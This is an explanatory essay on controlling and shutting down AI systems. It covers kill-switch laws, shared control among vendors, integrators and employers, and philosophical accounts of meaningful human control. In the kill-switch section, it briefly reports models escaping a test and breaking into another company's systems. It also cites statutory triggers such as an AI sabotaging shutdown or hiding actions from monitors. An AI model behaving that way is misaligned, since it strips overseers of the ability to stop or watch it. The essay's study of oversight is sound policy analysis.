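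The fallback can also do harm, as the increase in untrustworthy content suggests. If it did a quarter as much harm as the ranker, stopping the ranker in the earlier example would prevent $150 million of harm instead of $200 million, and the threshold would rise from 5% to 6.7%.

The unchanged attitudes are weaker evidence that the ranker was harmless than they may seem. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X suggests that a ranker's effects can continue after it is switched off, so years of ranked feeds may have shaped the participants on Facebook and Instagram in ways that three months without the ranker did not undo.

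### Three systems that went off

In November 2021 the American property company Zillow closed a business that bought and resold houses, using software to estimate their prices. It had paid more for many houses than it now expected to sell them for, and wrote down their value by about $304 million. Chief executive Rich Barton said house prices had proved much harder to forecast than the company had expected. Zillow cut about a quarter of its staff and needed several more months to sell the houses it already owned.

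Zillow switched off a system that had brought in most of its revenue that quarter through house sales. But the house-selling business was losing money, and Zillow could fall back on selling advertising to estate agents. The harm also appeared in the company's own accounts. An owner whose system makes a profit while harming other people has much less reason to switch it off.

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o was the model whose flattery it had tried to correct that spring. Many users complained, including some who had grown attached to the older model's manner. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. The first removal was part of a product launch, and OpenAI did not claim that there was an emergency, so the episode is little evidence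 of what the company would do in one. But it does show that a fallback with better test scores may not replace what people valued in the original.

In 2026, the US government used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Mondaq, the government feared that hackers could use Mythos to find and exploit weaknesses in other computer systems. Anthropic could not separate American users from everyone else, so it disabled the models for everyone. British businesses lost access without warning.

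Anthropic could stop its models, but not as precisely as the order required. In Ashby's terms, it had too few responses available, so Americans lost a service that the government had not asked it to take from them. Hosting the models in Britain would not have protected British customers, because the company could still have shut the service down remotely.

### Compulsory kill switches

Several governments have since considered requiring such switches by law or giving themselves the power to order their use. The Mondaq article notes that the EU's AI Act already lets authorities order the withdrawal of some high-risk AI systems, though nobody yet knows how this would work for a system hosted outside the EU.

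In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI had just disclosed that experimental models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Developers would have to be able to restrict access to a system, slow it, disable some of its capabilities or shut it down. They might also have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version, which would lower the cost of stopping the system.

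The secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures, starting with the mildest adequate one, after certain incidents. These incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitors, as well as unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The company would carry out the order, so the government would not get a switch of its own.

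Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that under the bill, a company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A system that earns $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, far less than the maximum fine. If the system earned $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day, the maximum fine would be about a quarter of its revenue. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported that the bill was still at a very early stage in September.

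Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law to stop cyberattacks immediately. Knight's losses support his view when harm happens quickly. The secretary would have to consult two other officials before issuing an order, and at Knight's rate of $10 million a minute, an hour of consultation would cost $600 million. Only automatic limits are fast enough to stop such losses, but an order could still help with harm that builds up over days.

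Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. This objection seems stronger against detailed safety standards than against a requirement that companies be able to shut a system down, an ability they can demonstrate in a drill.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a power over the data centers where AI runs. His amendment to a cybersecurity bill would make them install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government would give as much notice as possible before a shutdown, so that the operator could challenge it in the High Court. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an emergency power in the House of Lords in September.

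The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on September 11. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports a similar objection from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who doubts that a switch in one country would protect that country from systems built in the United States.

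Both are right about systems abroad. But Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group ControlAI backs Sobel's amendment, was thinking of attackers using a data center in Britain. Cutting its power could stop that part of an attack, even if the rest continued abroad.

California has gone further than either national government, though it has not yet passed a law. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. In September 2026, he ordered a panel of experts to consider a kill switch but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). On November 18, he released recommendations that include giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown.

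According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model to issue an emergency order. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. Developers could challenge the order in court, but it would apply in the meantime. This avoids the delay built into Sobel's proposal, but a mistaken order could do damage before a judge reviews it.

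Officials also need to learn of a danger before they can act. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel wants developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

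The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia told the news agency AFP, which wrote the RTL Today article, that talk of kill switches can encourage the misleading idea that AI's greatest danger is developing a will of its own. He considers growing dependence on AI a more concrete risk. Mandatory switches would do little about that dependence, because stopping a system would still be expensive.

A lawsuit could affect the owner's calculation more directly. The week Newsom released the recommendations, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If courts make owners pay for all the harm their systems do instead of a quarter of it, the owner in the earlier example would switch the system off at a 5% chance of harm instead of 20%.

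## Control divided among vendors, integrators and deploying firms

Making the owner pay for a system's harm is harder when several companies run the system together. A vendor supplies the AI model, an integrator builds a product on it, and a deployer uses the product on actual cases. Each can do things to the system that the others can't.

### One hiring screener

A hypothetical screener for job applications involves four organizations. A cloud provider runs the computers. A vendor has trained a language model and sells access to it over the internet. An integrator has written the model's instructions for rating an application from 0 to 100. An employer subscribes to the screener and interviews everyone who scores at least 70, though its recruiters can also invite people who score less. When someone applies, the integrator's software sends the application and the instructions to the vendor's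 model, then shows the recruiter the score.

| Component | Cloud provider | Model vendor | Integrator | Employer | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knows the load on its machines | Knows how it trained the model | Knows the instructions | Knows what the job requires | Knows some applicants |
| Predicting effects | Can forecast outages | Can test the model on general tasks | Can test a new version on old applications | Can compare scores with later performance at work | Can guess from experience |
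| Choosing the objective | No part in it | Decides what training rewards | Defines a good application | Picks criteria from a menu | No part in it |
| Intervening | Can limit capacity | Can block kinds of request | Can edit the instructions | Can move the cut-off | Can invite someone who scored too low |
| Reversing | Can restore stored files | Can bring back an old model | Can restore old instructions | Can reopen applications it kept | Can call a rejected applicant |
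| Switching off | Can stop everything on its machines | Can stop every product that uses the model | Can stop the screener for all customers | Can go back to reading applications | Can ignore scores, if the employer allows it |

All six components exist somewhere in this chain, but they may be useless against a fault that involves more than one company. Suppose the integrator instructs the model to favor "steady career progress". The phrase has little effect on the vendor's original model, but in March the vendor replaces it with one that follows instructions more closely, and the new model marks down people who took a year off to care for a child. The vendor's tests show an improvement, and the integrator hasn't changed anything.

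The employer gets 10,000 applications a year, of which 1,500 come from people with a career break. The share of these people who score at least 70 falls from 20% to 12%, so 120 of them a year lose an interview. Whether anyone can notice depends on how many cases they see:

| Who is looking | Applicants with a career break | Average number who pass, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One of the employer's 20 recruiters | About 6 a month | 1.25 and 0.75 |
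| The employer | 125 a month | 25 and 15 |
| The integrator, with 200 similar customers | About 830 a day | 167 and 100 |

No recruiter could tell this drop from chance variation. The employer would have fairly good evidence after a month, but only if it recorded career breaks. The integrator could see the drop within a day, but it may have promised its customers not to study their applicants.

Fixing the fault is no easier. The vendor could restore the old model, but nobody has told it about the harm. The integrator could delete the phrase responsible if it knew which one it was. The employer could lower the cut-off, but that would let in more applicants overall and leave those with a career break at the same disadvantage. A recruiter could reverse individual rejections, but would have to find the wrongly rejected applicants among more than 8,000 rejections a year. The chain as a whole might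 pass Kalman's tests of controllability and observability even though each company, with only its own controls and measurements, fails them.

### How the division weakens control

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argue that several companies working together produce an automated system's outcome, and that each company can see only a limited way along the supply chain. They call this limit the "accountability horizon". An employer, for example, may not know which vendor's model produces the scores it uses.

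*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may never hear of a risk. A company further up the chain may know about it but keep quiet, most likely for commercial reasons. The company may not realize that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several companies' technologies interact, and appear only once someone uses the finished product. The fault in the screener came from such an interaction, so it might have stayed hidden even if each company had been more open about its own part.

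The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. That is fairer than blaming the employer for everything, but it could reward ignorance, because a vendor that never asks what people use its model for would know less and so bear less responsibility. The rule would work better if it also counted what a company could easily have found out.

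In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2023), David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed engineers who often regarded the harms that responsible-AI guidelines cover as outside their power or responsibility, since they built only one module of a larger product. It is less clear how common this division of work is, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) observes that researchers have done relatively little to document which companies depend on which.

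Vendors have the most power when they change or retire a model. Running old models takes up computers that a vendor may want for newer models, so it may set a date after which the old version stops working. The integrator then has to move to a new version, even if it hasn't finished testing that version. Even if the new model is better on average, the same cut-off score, such as 70, may let through different people.

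A company can also weaken products built on its technology without singling any of them out. Gamba and colleagues describe how Google changed what extensions to its Chrome browser may do, under a plan announced in 2019. Google did not ban ad blockers, but extensions that used to inspect and cancel requests as they happened now have to give the browser a limited set of rules in advance. Google cited security and speed, and developers disagree about how much blocking has suffered in practice. The ad blockers' developers still fully understood their code and chose its objective, but Google decided what the code could do.

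Contracts can make such changes harder to find. A vendor may forbid customers from probing how its model works, partly because it fears distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs. This fear is reasonable. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Elon Musk admitted under oath that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs. But an employer checking a screener for bias might also need to send thousands of systematic queries, which the vendor could mistake for an attempt to copy the model.

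Companies also pass the risk of an interruption on to their customers. Mondaq advises businesses whose services depend on AI to consider reserving a right to suspend service in their customer contracts, and not to promise more reliability than their suppliers do. This is sensible for each company, but if they all follow it, the harm from a failure falls on people who can't protect themselves by contract, which in hiring means the applicants.

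### OpenAI and Cursor

A recent dispute shows how much power a vendor has over an integrator's product, and what limits that power. Cursor is a coding tool that uses AI models from several vendors. Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and provide no new ones before then.

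OpenAI could do this because its contract let it cancel within a limited time if Cursor changed owners. It gave the maximum notice the contract allowed, about eleven weeks. It said it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it. OpenAI's own control was also limited, since it could not watch everything customers did with its models, and ending the contract was one of the few strong measures available to it.

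Programmers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor had no say in whether the models stayed available there. They could have kept some access by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access key, but *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (Tom's Guide, 2026) explains that this would not have worked for several features, including automatic code completion and background agents.

Cursor itself was less exposed. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Truell had a reason to play down the loss, and the figure doesn't measure how much those users relied on OpenAI. Still, Cursor had other suppliers, including Anthropic, whose co-founder Tom Brown said it would continue to add computing power for its Claude models in the tool.

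OpenAI never cut off access. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that on November 12 it extended the arrangement without setting a new end date. On December 2 the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections around how people can use the models and their outputs.

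The companies have not published those protections or the price, and OpenAI has not explained why it reversed its decision. TechCrunch suggested, according to Clubic, that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI in a product it had just bought for $60 billion. If so, cutting off access would have cost OpenAI revenue, just as shutting down a system does for an owner who earns revenue from it. A small integrator with one supplier and nothing to offer in return could hardly count on a similar reversal.

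### TikTok's recommender in the United States

Several companies are now involved with TikTok's American recommender because the US government wanted to separate TikTok's US business from its Chinese owner, ByteDance. A 2024 law required ByteDance to reduce its share of that business to below 20%. In January 2026 a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over content moderation and data protection for TikTok's about 200 million American users.

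| Part | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Shares in the joint venture | Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX, 15% each; other new investors, 5%; existing investors in ByteDance, 30.1%; ByteDance, 19.9% |
| Original recommender | ByteDance, which leases it to the joint venture |
| Retraining, testing and updating | The joint venture, using American users' data |
| Hosting and security | Oracle |
| Source code review | Employees of the joint venture |
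| Advertising and online shopping | TikTok's existing US companies |

The Business Times' *What the TikTok deal means for the app’s future in the US* (2026) gives the shares and adds that ByteDance was expected to keep control of advertising and shopping. Jacobs describes the lease in *TikTok's long-running US saga ends with a deal that averts a ban*, and an announcement published by Silver Lake describes the retraining. But Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) noted in January that it was not fully clear who owned the algorithm.

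The joint venture's control depends largely on the terms of the lease, such as whether ByteDance can end it and whether the joint venture gets later improvements. Retraining on American data changes what the model has learned, but can leave its design and objective unchanged. Reviewing the source code would not reveal a preference that the model learned from its data, so the joint venture would also have to test the recommender on many users.

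The objective may be the hardest part to change, because a less absorbing feed would probably cost the companies that sell the advertisements some revenue. The joint venture that runs the ranker would have to consider the advertising business, which it doesn't run.

In July 2026 the Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* concluded that the joint venture functions independently of ByteDance and has revised the recommender. The opinion is weak evidence about which videos the recommender now favors, because it addresses only whether a ban on TikTok on government devices covers the new version. It also comes from the administration that approved the deal, and the revision it describes was meant to protect government information.

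Outsiders have had little chance to check the code review or the retraining. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that, four months after the deal, the joint venture had released little more information about either, not even a timetable. TikTok's US security director was due to speak at a congressional event in August, but the company withdrew, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which cites The Information. TikTok has since agreed to discuss its algorithms at a public roundtable on December 15.

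Politico reported in October that TikTok's American staff still work regularly with ByteDance colleagues on new features and moderation. Menow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026) summarizes the investigation and stresses that it found no evidence of Chinese authorities controlling the recommendations. The cooperation may only mean that the joint venture doesn't yet have all the skills needed to run TikTok, but in that case it would struggle to run the recommender without ByteDance's help.

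### What European law lets each company do

The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk and divides the duties between "providers" and "deployers". The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. For the screener, the provider is the integrator, not the cloud company, and the deployer is the employer.

The integrator must design the screener so that the people overseeing it can interpret its scores, override them and stop the system. The integrator must also fix or withdraw a product that breaks the rules and report serious incidents to the authorities. The employer must choose overseers who have the competence, training and authority to oversee the screener. If the employer suspects a serious risk, it must suspend the system and inform the integrator.

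Both must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only those under their own control. An employer whose scores sit on the integrator's servers may therefore need a contract to see them. The Act also requires component suppliers to agree in writing with the integrator on what information and technical access they will provide. Since August 2025, a vendor that launches a general-purpose model has also had to give integrators documentation about what the model can and can't do.

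An employer that substantially changes the screener takes on the integrator's duties. This is reasonable because the integrator can't vouch for changes it didn't make. But the rule also gives employers a reason to leave a flawed product alone and wait for the integrator to fix it.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that amendments have moved the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to hiring. Until then, employers and integrators depend mainly on whatever powers they have negotiated.

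### When division helps

A single company that held all six components could fix the screener quickly, but it could also hide the fault. An employer that built its own screener might not want to know which applicants it wrongly rejects. When several companies are involved, one may have a reason to look for these errors. An integrator that uses models from three vendors can compare them on the same applications and drop the worst.

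Dividing control also preserves alternatives. Firefox kept the older interface for extensions when Chrome replaced it, so people who want the most powerful ad blockers can switch to Firefox. Google's power over extensions is limited to its own browser, though most people may never switch.

Checks by several companies catch more faults only if each company takes its own check seriously. Suppose the vendor's tests catch 60% of faults, the integrator's catch 50% and the employer's catch 40%, all independently. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%, so they catch 88%. If each company relies on the others and catches half as many faults, together they miss 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 42%, and catch 58%. That is slightly less than the vendor would catch alone with its original tests. All three might also miss the same faults, such as those affecting a group that none of them recorded.

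The case for dividing control among companies is strongest when they have different information and interests, and someone can act on what any of them finds.

### Putting the parts back together

Companies can arrange this without merging, for example by pinning a version of the model. The integrator names a release, and the vendor promises not to change it until an agreed date. Before that date, the integrator can send each application to both the old and the new model while using only the old scores. In the career-break example, a day of this would have shown the drop before anyone lost an interview because of it. But the vendor has to keep two models running, and a pinned model keeps its faults, including any security problems found since its release.

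Logs can help people trace a decision to its cause if they record the application, the instructions, the model version, the score and the recruiter's decision. The employer could then see, for example, that rejections rose on the day the version changed. Such records also put applicants' privacy at risk. The Indian Express reports that developers liked Cursor partly for its zero-data-retention arrangements. These protect customers' data but leave less to investigate when something goes wrong. Companies can reduce this conflict by keeping full records with the employer and sharing only version numbers and totals for each group.

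Contracts can also require companies to tell each other about incidents. The employer would report suspicious rejections to the integrator, which would pass them to the vendor within a fixed time. The vendor should also warn every integrator if it learns that its new model follows instructions more literally, because only the integrators know what their instructions say. Each company should name a person with the power to pause the screener, or reports will be passed along without anyone acting on them.

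A second supplier helps if a vendor retires a model or ends a contract. If two vendors each fail 1% of the time, an employer that depends on one of them loses about 88 hours of service a year. If the failures are independent, both vendors are down at once for less than an hour a year. The failures won't be independent if both vendors rent computers from the same cloud provider, or if a government order covers them both, as one order covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

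The replacement model would also score people differently, so an employer that switches halfway through hiring for a job would judge early and late applicants by different standards. The employer would do better to rescore everyone or finish hiring for that job by hand.

Small employers may not be able to obtain any of this. Mondaq warns that customers who buy cheap, off-the-shelf products will find it difficult to negotiate remedies for suspended service, while larger outsourcing deals leave more room to bargain. An integrator with hundreds of small customers could negotiate with the vendor for all of them, but it would still have to pass the terms it won on to them.

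## Whether partial control is still control

A small employer that subscribes to a hiring screener can ignore its scores or cancel the subscription, but it cannot choose which traits raise an applicant's score. Whether this partial control is still control depends on what "control" means.

Philosophers have long studied the related question of how much control people need over their actions before others can fairly praise or blame them. Most of this work is about individuals rather than companies or software, but it shows that the word "control" covers at least two different abilities.

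### Two drivers who turn right

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, separates these abilities with two imaginary drivers. The first wants to turn right, so he signals, turns the wheel and guides the car around the corner. He could have chosen to go left, and the car would have gone left.

The other driver makes the same turn in the same way, but his steering has a fault he doesn't know about. If he tried to go anywhere else, the car would still veer right, along the same path. He never tries, so the fault has no effect.

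Both drivers guide the car to the right, so both have what Fischer calls guidance control. Only the driver whose steering works could also have guided it elsewhere, which gives him regulative control as well. Fischer says the driver with faulty steering controls the car but does not have control over it.

Fischer argues that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. In another example, Matthew sees a child struggling in the sea and dives in to help. If he had considered walking on, overwhelming guilt would have forced him to save the child anyway. He could not have done otherwise, but he still deserves praise because he decided to help before guilt could force him to.

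Fischer and the philosopher Mark Ravizza set two conditions for guidance control. The action must come from a way of deciding that responds to reasons, and that way of deciding must be the person's own.

The way to check the first condition is to keep the way of deciding fixed and vary the reasons. The driver passes if, deciding as he actually did, he would have tried to go left on seeing a roadblock to the right. He need not act on every good reason, since weak-willed people are responsible for what they do. But the reasons he recognizes must form a sensible pattern. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, describe someone who sees that $5 million is too much for a concert ticket but doesn't see that $6 million is. Without some explanation for this, the person would not be responsible for buying a ticket.

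For the driver to guide the car and not just his own hands, the car's path must depend on how he turns the wheel. In judging this, Fischer ignores anything that would have interfered but didn't, such as the steering fault. With the steering working as it actually did, a different turn of the wheel would have sent the car somewhere else.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain that the second condition requires people to take responsibility for how they decide. They must see that their choices affect the world and that others may therefore react to them morally. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, but a person acting under brainwashing does not meet the condition.

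An engineer would say the faulty car fails Kalman's test of controllability, because no turn of the wheel will take it left. This is compatible with Fischer's verdict, because his test is about how an actual result came about, while Kalman's is about what someone can make a system do. A platform needs Kalman's kind of control to make changes and Fischer's kind to hold someone responsible for what happened.

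### Four people in charge of a feed

Four hypothetical people at different platforms have different mixtures of these abilities. A founder who owns her whole company lowers the weight on replies because they cause too many quarrels. A product manager at a listed company makes the same change for the same reason, but his board would have reversed any change that cut revenue by more than 1%. A reviewer has a working button that stops a post from spreading, but she never opens her queue. A contractor signs a daily form certifying the feed, but the form has no space for objections and no effect.

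| Person | Guides what the ranker does | Could make it do something else |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Yes | Yes |
| Product manager | Yes | Only within the board's limit |
| Reviewer | No | Yes, one post at a time |
| Contractor | No | No |

The product manager resembles the driver with faulty steering only if the board's limit played no part in his decision. In practice he would probably know about the limit and never propose anything that exceeded it, so the limit would affect his choices, whereas the hidden fault does not affect the driver's. He still guides the choice among the options he has left and can fairly be held responsible for it. It would be unfair to blame him for the options he lacks, though one might blame him for never arguing with the board.

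The reviewer could change what happens but guides none of it. She may still be responsible, because on Fischer's account guidance control also covers things people fail to do. In one of his cases, John sees a drowning child and decides not to bother helping, unaware that sharks would have eaten him on the way. John is responsible for not trying but not for failing to save the child, because he could not have succeeded. If the reviewer's button were disconnected, she would likewise be responsible only for not trying to stop harmful posts. Because the button works, she may also be responsible for their spread, provided she should have known what was in the queue.

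A person can be responsible for failing to control something without controlling it. For a user who wants fewer quarrels, the reviewer could be more useful than a manager whose board won't let him go any further, but only if she starts opening her queue.

### Being ready to intervene

People can also guide something without intervening. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, quotes Harry Frankfurt's example of a driver coasting downhill who is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, so he never adjusts them. Frankfurt wrote in 1978 that the car is still under the driver's guidance, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively. Di Nucci calls this a passive form of control. It is similar to the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of virtual control, in which something that plays no active part in producing behavior would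 correct it if necessary.

Passive control matters for feeds because nobody could choose every list by hand. An owner who leaves a good ranker alone for a month may be in control of it the whole time. The reviewer who never opens her queue also leaves the ranker alone, but unlike Frankfurt's driver, who watches the road, she isn't checking what it does.

Readiness to intervene has several parts, and weakness in any one limits the result. Suppose a reviewer sees half of the harmful posts that the ranker is about to spread, recognizes 80% of those, and acts in time on half of the ones she recognizes. She stops 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%, of the harmful posts. Recognizing every harmful post she sees would raise this only to 25%, whereas always acting in time would raise it to 40%.

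How much monitoring is enough depends on what the person is supposed to control. A reviewer who reads 150 randomly chosen posts a day will miss almost every harmful post on a large platform. But if a faulty update makes 2% of posts harmful, she has a 95% chance of seeing at least one that day (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). If she recognizes the post as a sign of a wider fault, she can warn the engineers, but she cannot protect a particular user from a particular post.

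Readiness also takes skill, which can fade when people seldom need it. Chin and colleagues count the decline of decision-making skills after long use of AI as one way people lose control. An engineer who last restored an old model three years ago may still have the authority to do it but not remember which other systems have to change at the same time. Regular drills would maintain the skill and show whether people still have it.

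Finally, the person has to monitor the effects they are supposed to control. Frankfurt's driver can see where his car is going, but an executive who watches only the time people spend in the app doesn't see its other effects on them.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended guidance control to people who act through machines, starting with weapons that select their own targets. Campaigners and several governments had demanded "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

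A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if either were different. Good results alone don't prove that a system meets this condition. For example, one image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies without error, but it was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a ranker might show people plenty of posts by friends, as its owner intended, but only because those posts get replies. If the friends started quarreling, it would show their posts even more.

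The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be able to understand that others may hold them to account for it. Responsibility can go back to an earlier time, as it does for a drunk driver who could not drive safely but chose to start drinking.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organization can fail this condition even if everyone means well. In their example, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The hiring screener could fail in the same way. The integrator's engineers might know how much a new model could change the scores but see hiring as the employer's business, while the employer accepts responsibility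 for hiring but thinks the scores are stable.

On this account, someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on does not have meaningful control. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, similarly urges the US Department of Defense to stop evaluating AI by whether a human is in or on the "loop", because what matters is how and to what extent people keep control of the process. Meaningful control also does not require someone to be present at every decision. Designers can improve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine, for example by giving self-driving cars a separate lane if they cannot cope with cyclists. Similarly, a platform could stop recommending medical posts if its software cannot tell good medical advice from bad.

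A ranker may respond closely to its owner's reasons but not at all to its users'. Suppose the owner wants advertising revenue and the users want fewer quarrels. The ranker shows more video when advertisers start paying more for it, but doesn't change when users complain about quarrels.

This ranker could still be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons but do not specify whose, and they accept that a controlled system can pursue bad goals. In their example, a commander carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons, bad as they are, and the commander is clearly to blame. In the same way, the owner could control the quarrelsome feed, provided someone at the company understands its effects and accepts responsibility for them.

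But the condition refers to "relevant" moral reasons, and people can disagree about which reasons are relevant. If the users' wishes are among them, the ranker fails the condition. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that systems should track normative reasons, which actually count in favor of an action, and not just the reasons that motivate the people in charge. On that view, an owner's desire for revenue would not be enough if there were better reasons to reduce the quarreling.

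It seems wiser to treat who controls a system and whether they control it well as separate questions. Otherwise, the owner of a harmful feed could cite the harm as proof that nobody was in control. The drawback is that users can take little comfort from hearing that a feed is under human control.

### Reasons that a system misses or cannot settle

Todd and Tognazzini raised a problem for guidance control that also affects tracking. They imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can recognize anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot recognize yours. His way of deciding responds to reasons in general, so he seems to have guidance control. But it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognize.

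Fischer and Ravizza could reply that the reasons Tony recognizes form too strange a pattern to count. But then Tony would also not be responsible for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognize. Fischer and Ravizza could instead claim that anyone who recognizes one reason of a certain type can recognize them all. This is more plausible, but Tony could be unable to recognize a whole type of reason, such as pain, and still respond to every other type. Todd and Tognazzini prefer to add the condition that the person must be able to recognize the reason that actually applies.

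Automated systems can have similar blind spots. Suppose moderation software gets every post in one minority language wrong and every other post right, and that language accounts for 0.5% of posts. An audit that reported only the software's 99.5% accuracy would not reveal that it fails everyone who writes in that language. To apply Todd and Tognazzini's condition, the auditor would have to test the software on posts in that language. Meeting it would still not be enough for reliable control, because the condition requires only that recognizing the reason is possible, not that it happens often.

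Tony's blindness excuses him, but the software's does not necessarily excuse the company that chose it. If someone at the company could have tested the software in that language and didn't, the responsibility goes back to that decision, as it does with the drunk driver.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that cases where the reasons do not settle what to do are a problem for both tracking and tracing. For example, a ranker might have to decide whether to place a moving story about a neighbor above a clear explanation of a new tax. Neither is better overall, and making one slightly better would not settle the matter. Because the reasons allow either order, they do not determine which one the ranker should produce, and nobody can justify the actual order by citing a better reason for it.

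One reply is that people can still take responsibility for how the system breaks such ties, as they do when they toss a coin. They could also let users decide. But unlike a coin, a ranker that breaks a million ties by choosing the post people will look at longer tilts the whole feed in one direction, even though each choice was acceptable by itself. Whoever sets the rule for ties is therefore making a decision about the whole feed, and there may be good reasons for or against it.

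### Degrees, levels and delegation

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system that fails either tracking or tracing is not under meaningful human control at all. Chin and colleagues also list requirements for control: people must be able to set and change goals, and they need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and subsystems whose goals fit their own. But they deny that anyone ever has absolute control, because no goal is certain and no loop works perfectly. In their view, control varies with the goal and with the person who sets it.

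Someone can control a goal without controlling all the smaller goals within it. Chin and colleagues mention a shepherd who, with a dog, can move a flock without controlling each sheep at all times. Suppose each of 100 sheep has an independent 5% chance of straying. The shepherd has about a 99% chance of getting at least 90 of them home, but only a 0.6% chance of getting them all home. Whether the shepherd has control depends on whether the goal is to bring home most of the flock or every sheep.

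Chin and colleagues would probably deny that the driver with the faulty steering controls where his car goes. They exclude goals that would be met whatever the person did, and his car would have gone right whichever way he steered. They also require people to be able to change their goals. An owner who reliably increases engagement but could never give it up as a goal would have guidance control in Fischer's sense but would not meet this second requirement.

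Giving up some control can also increase control overall. Van de Poel and Sand write in *Responsibility beyond Control* that Di Nucci has argued that people use autonomous technologies to gain more control. Chin and colleagues describe his "control paradox", in which more control in some areas tends to come with less in others.

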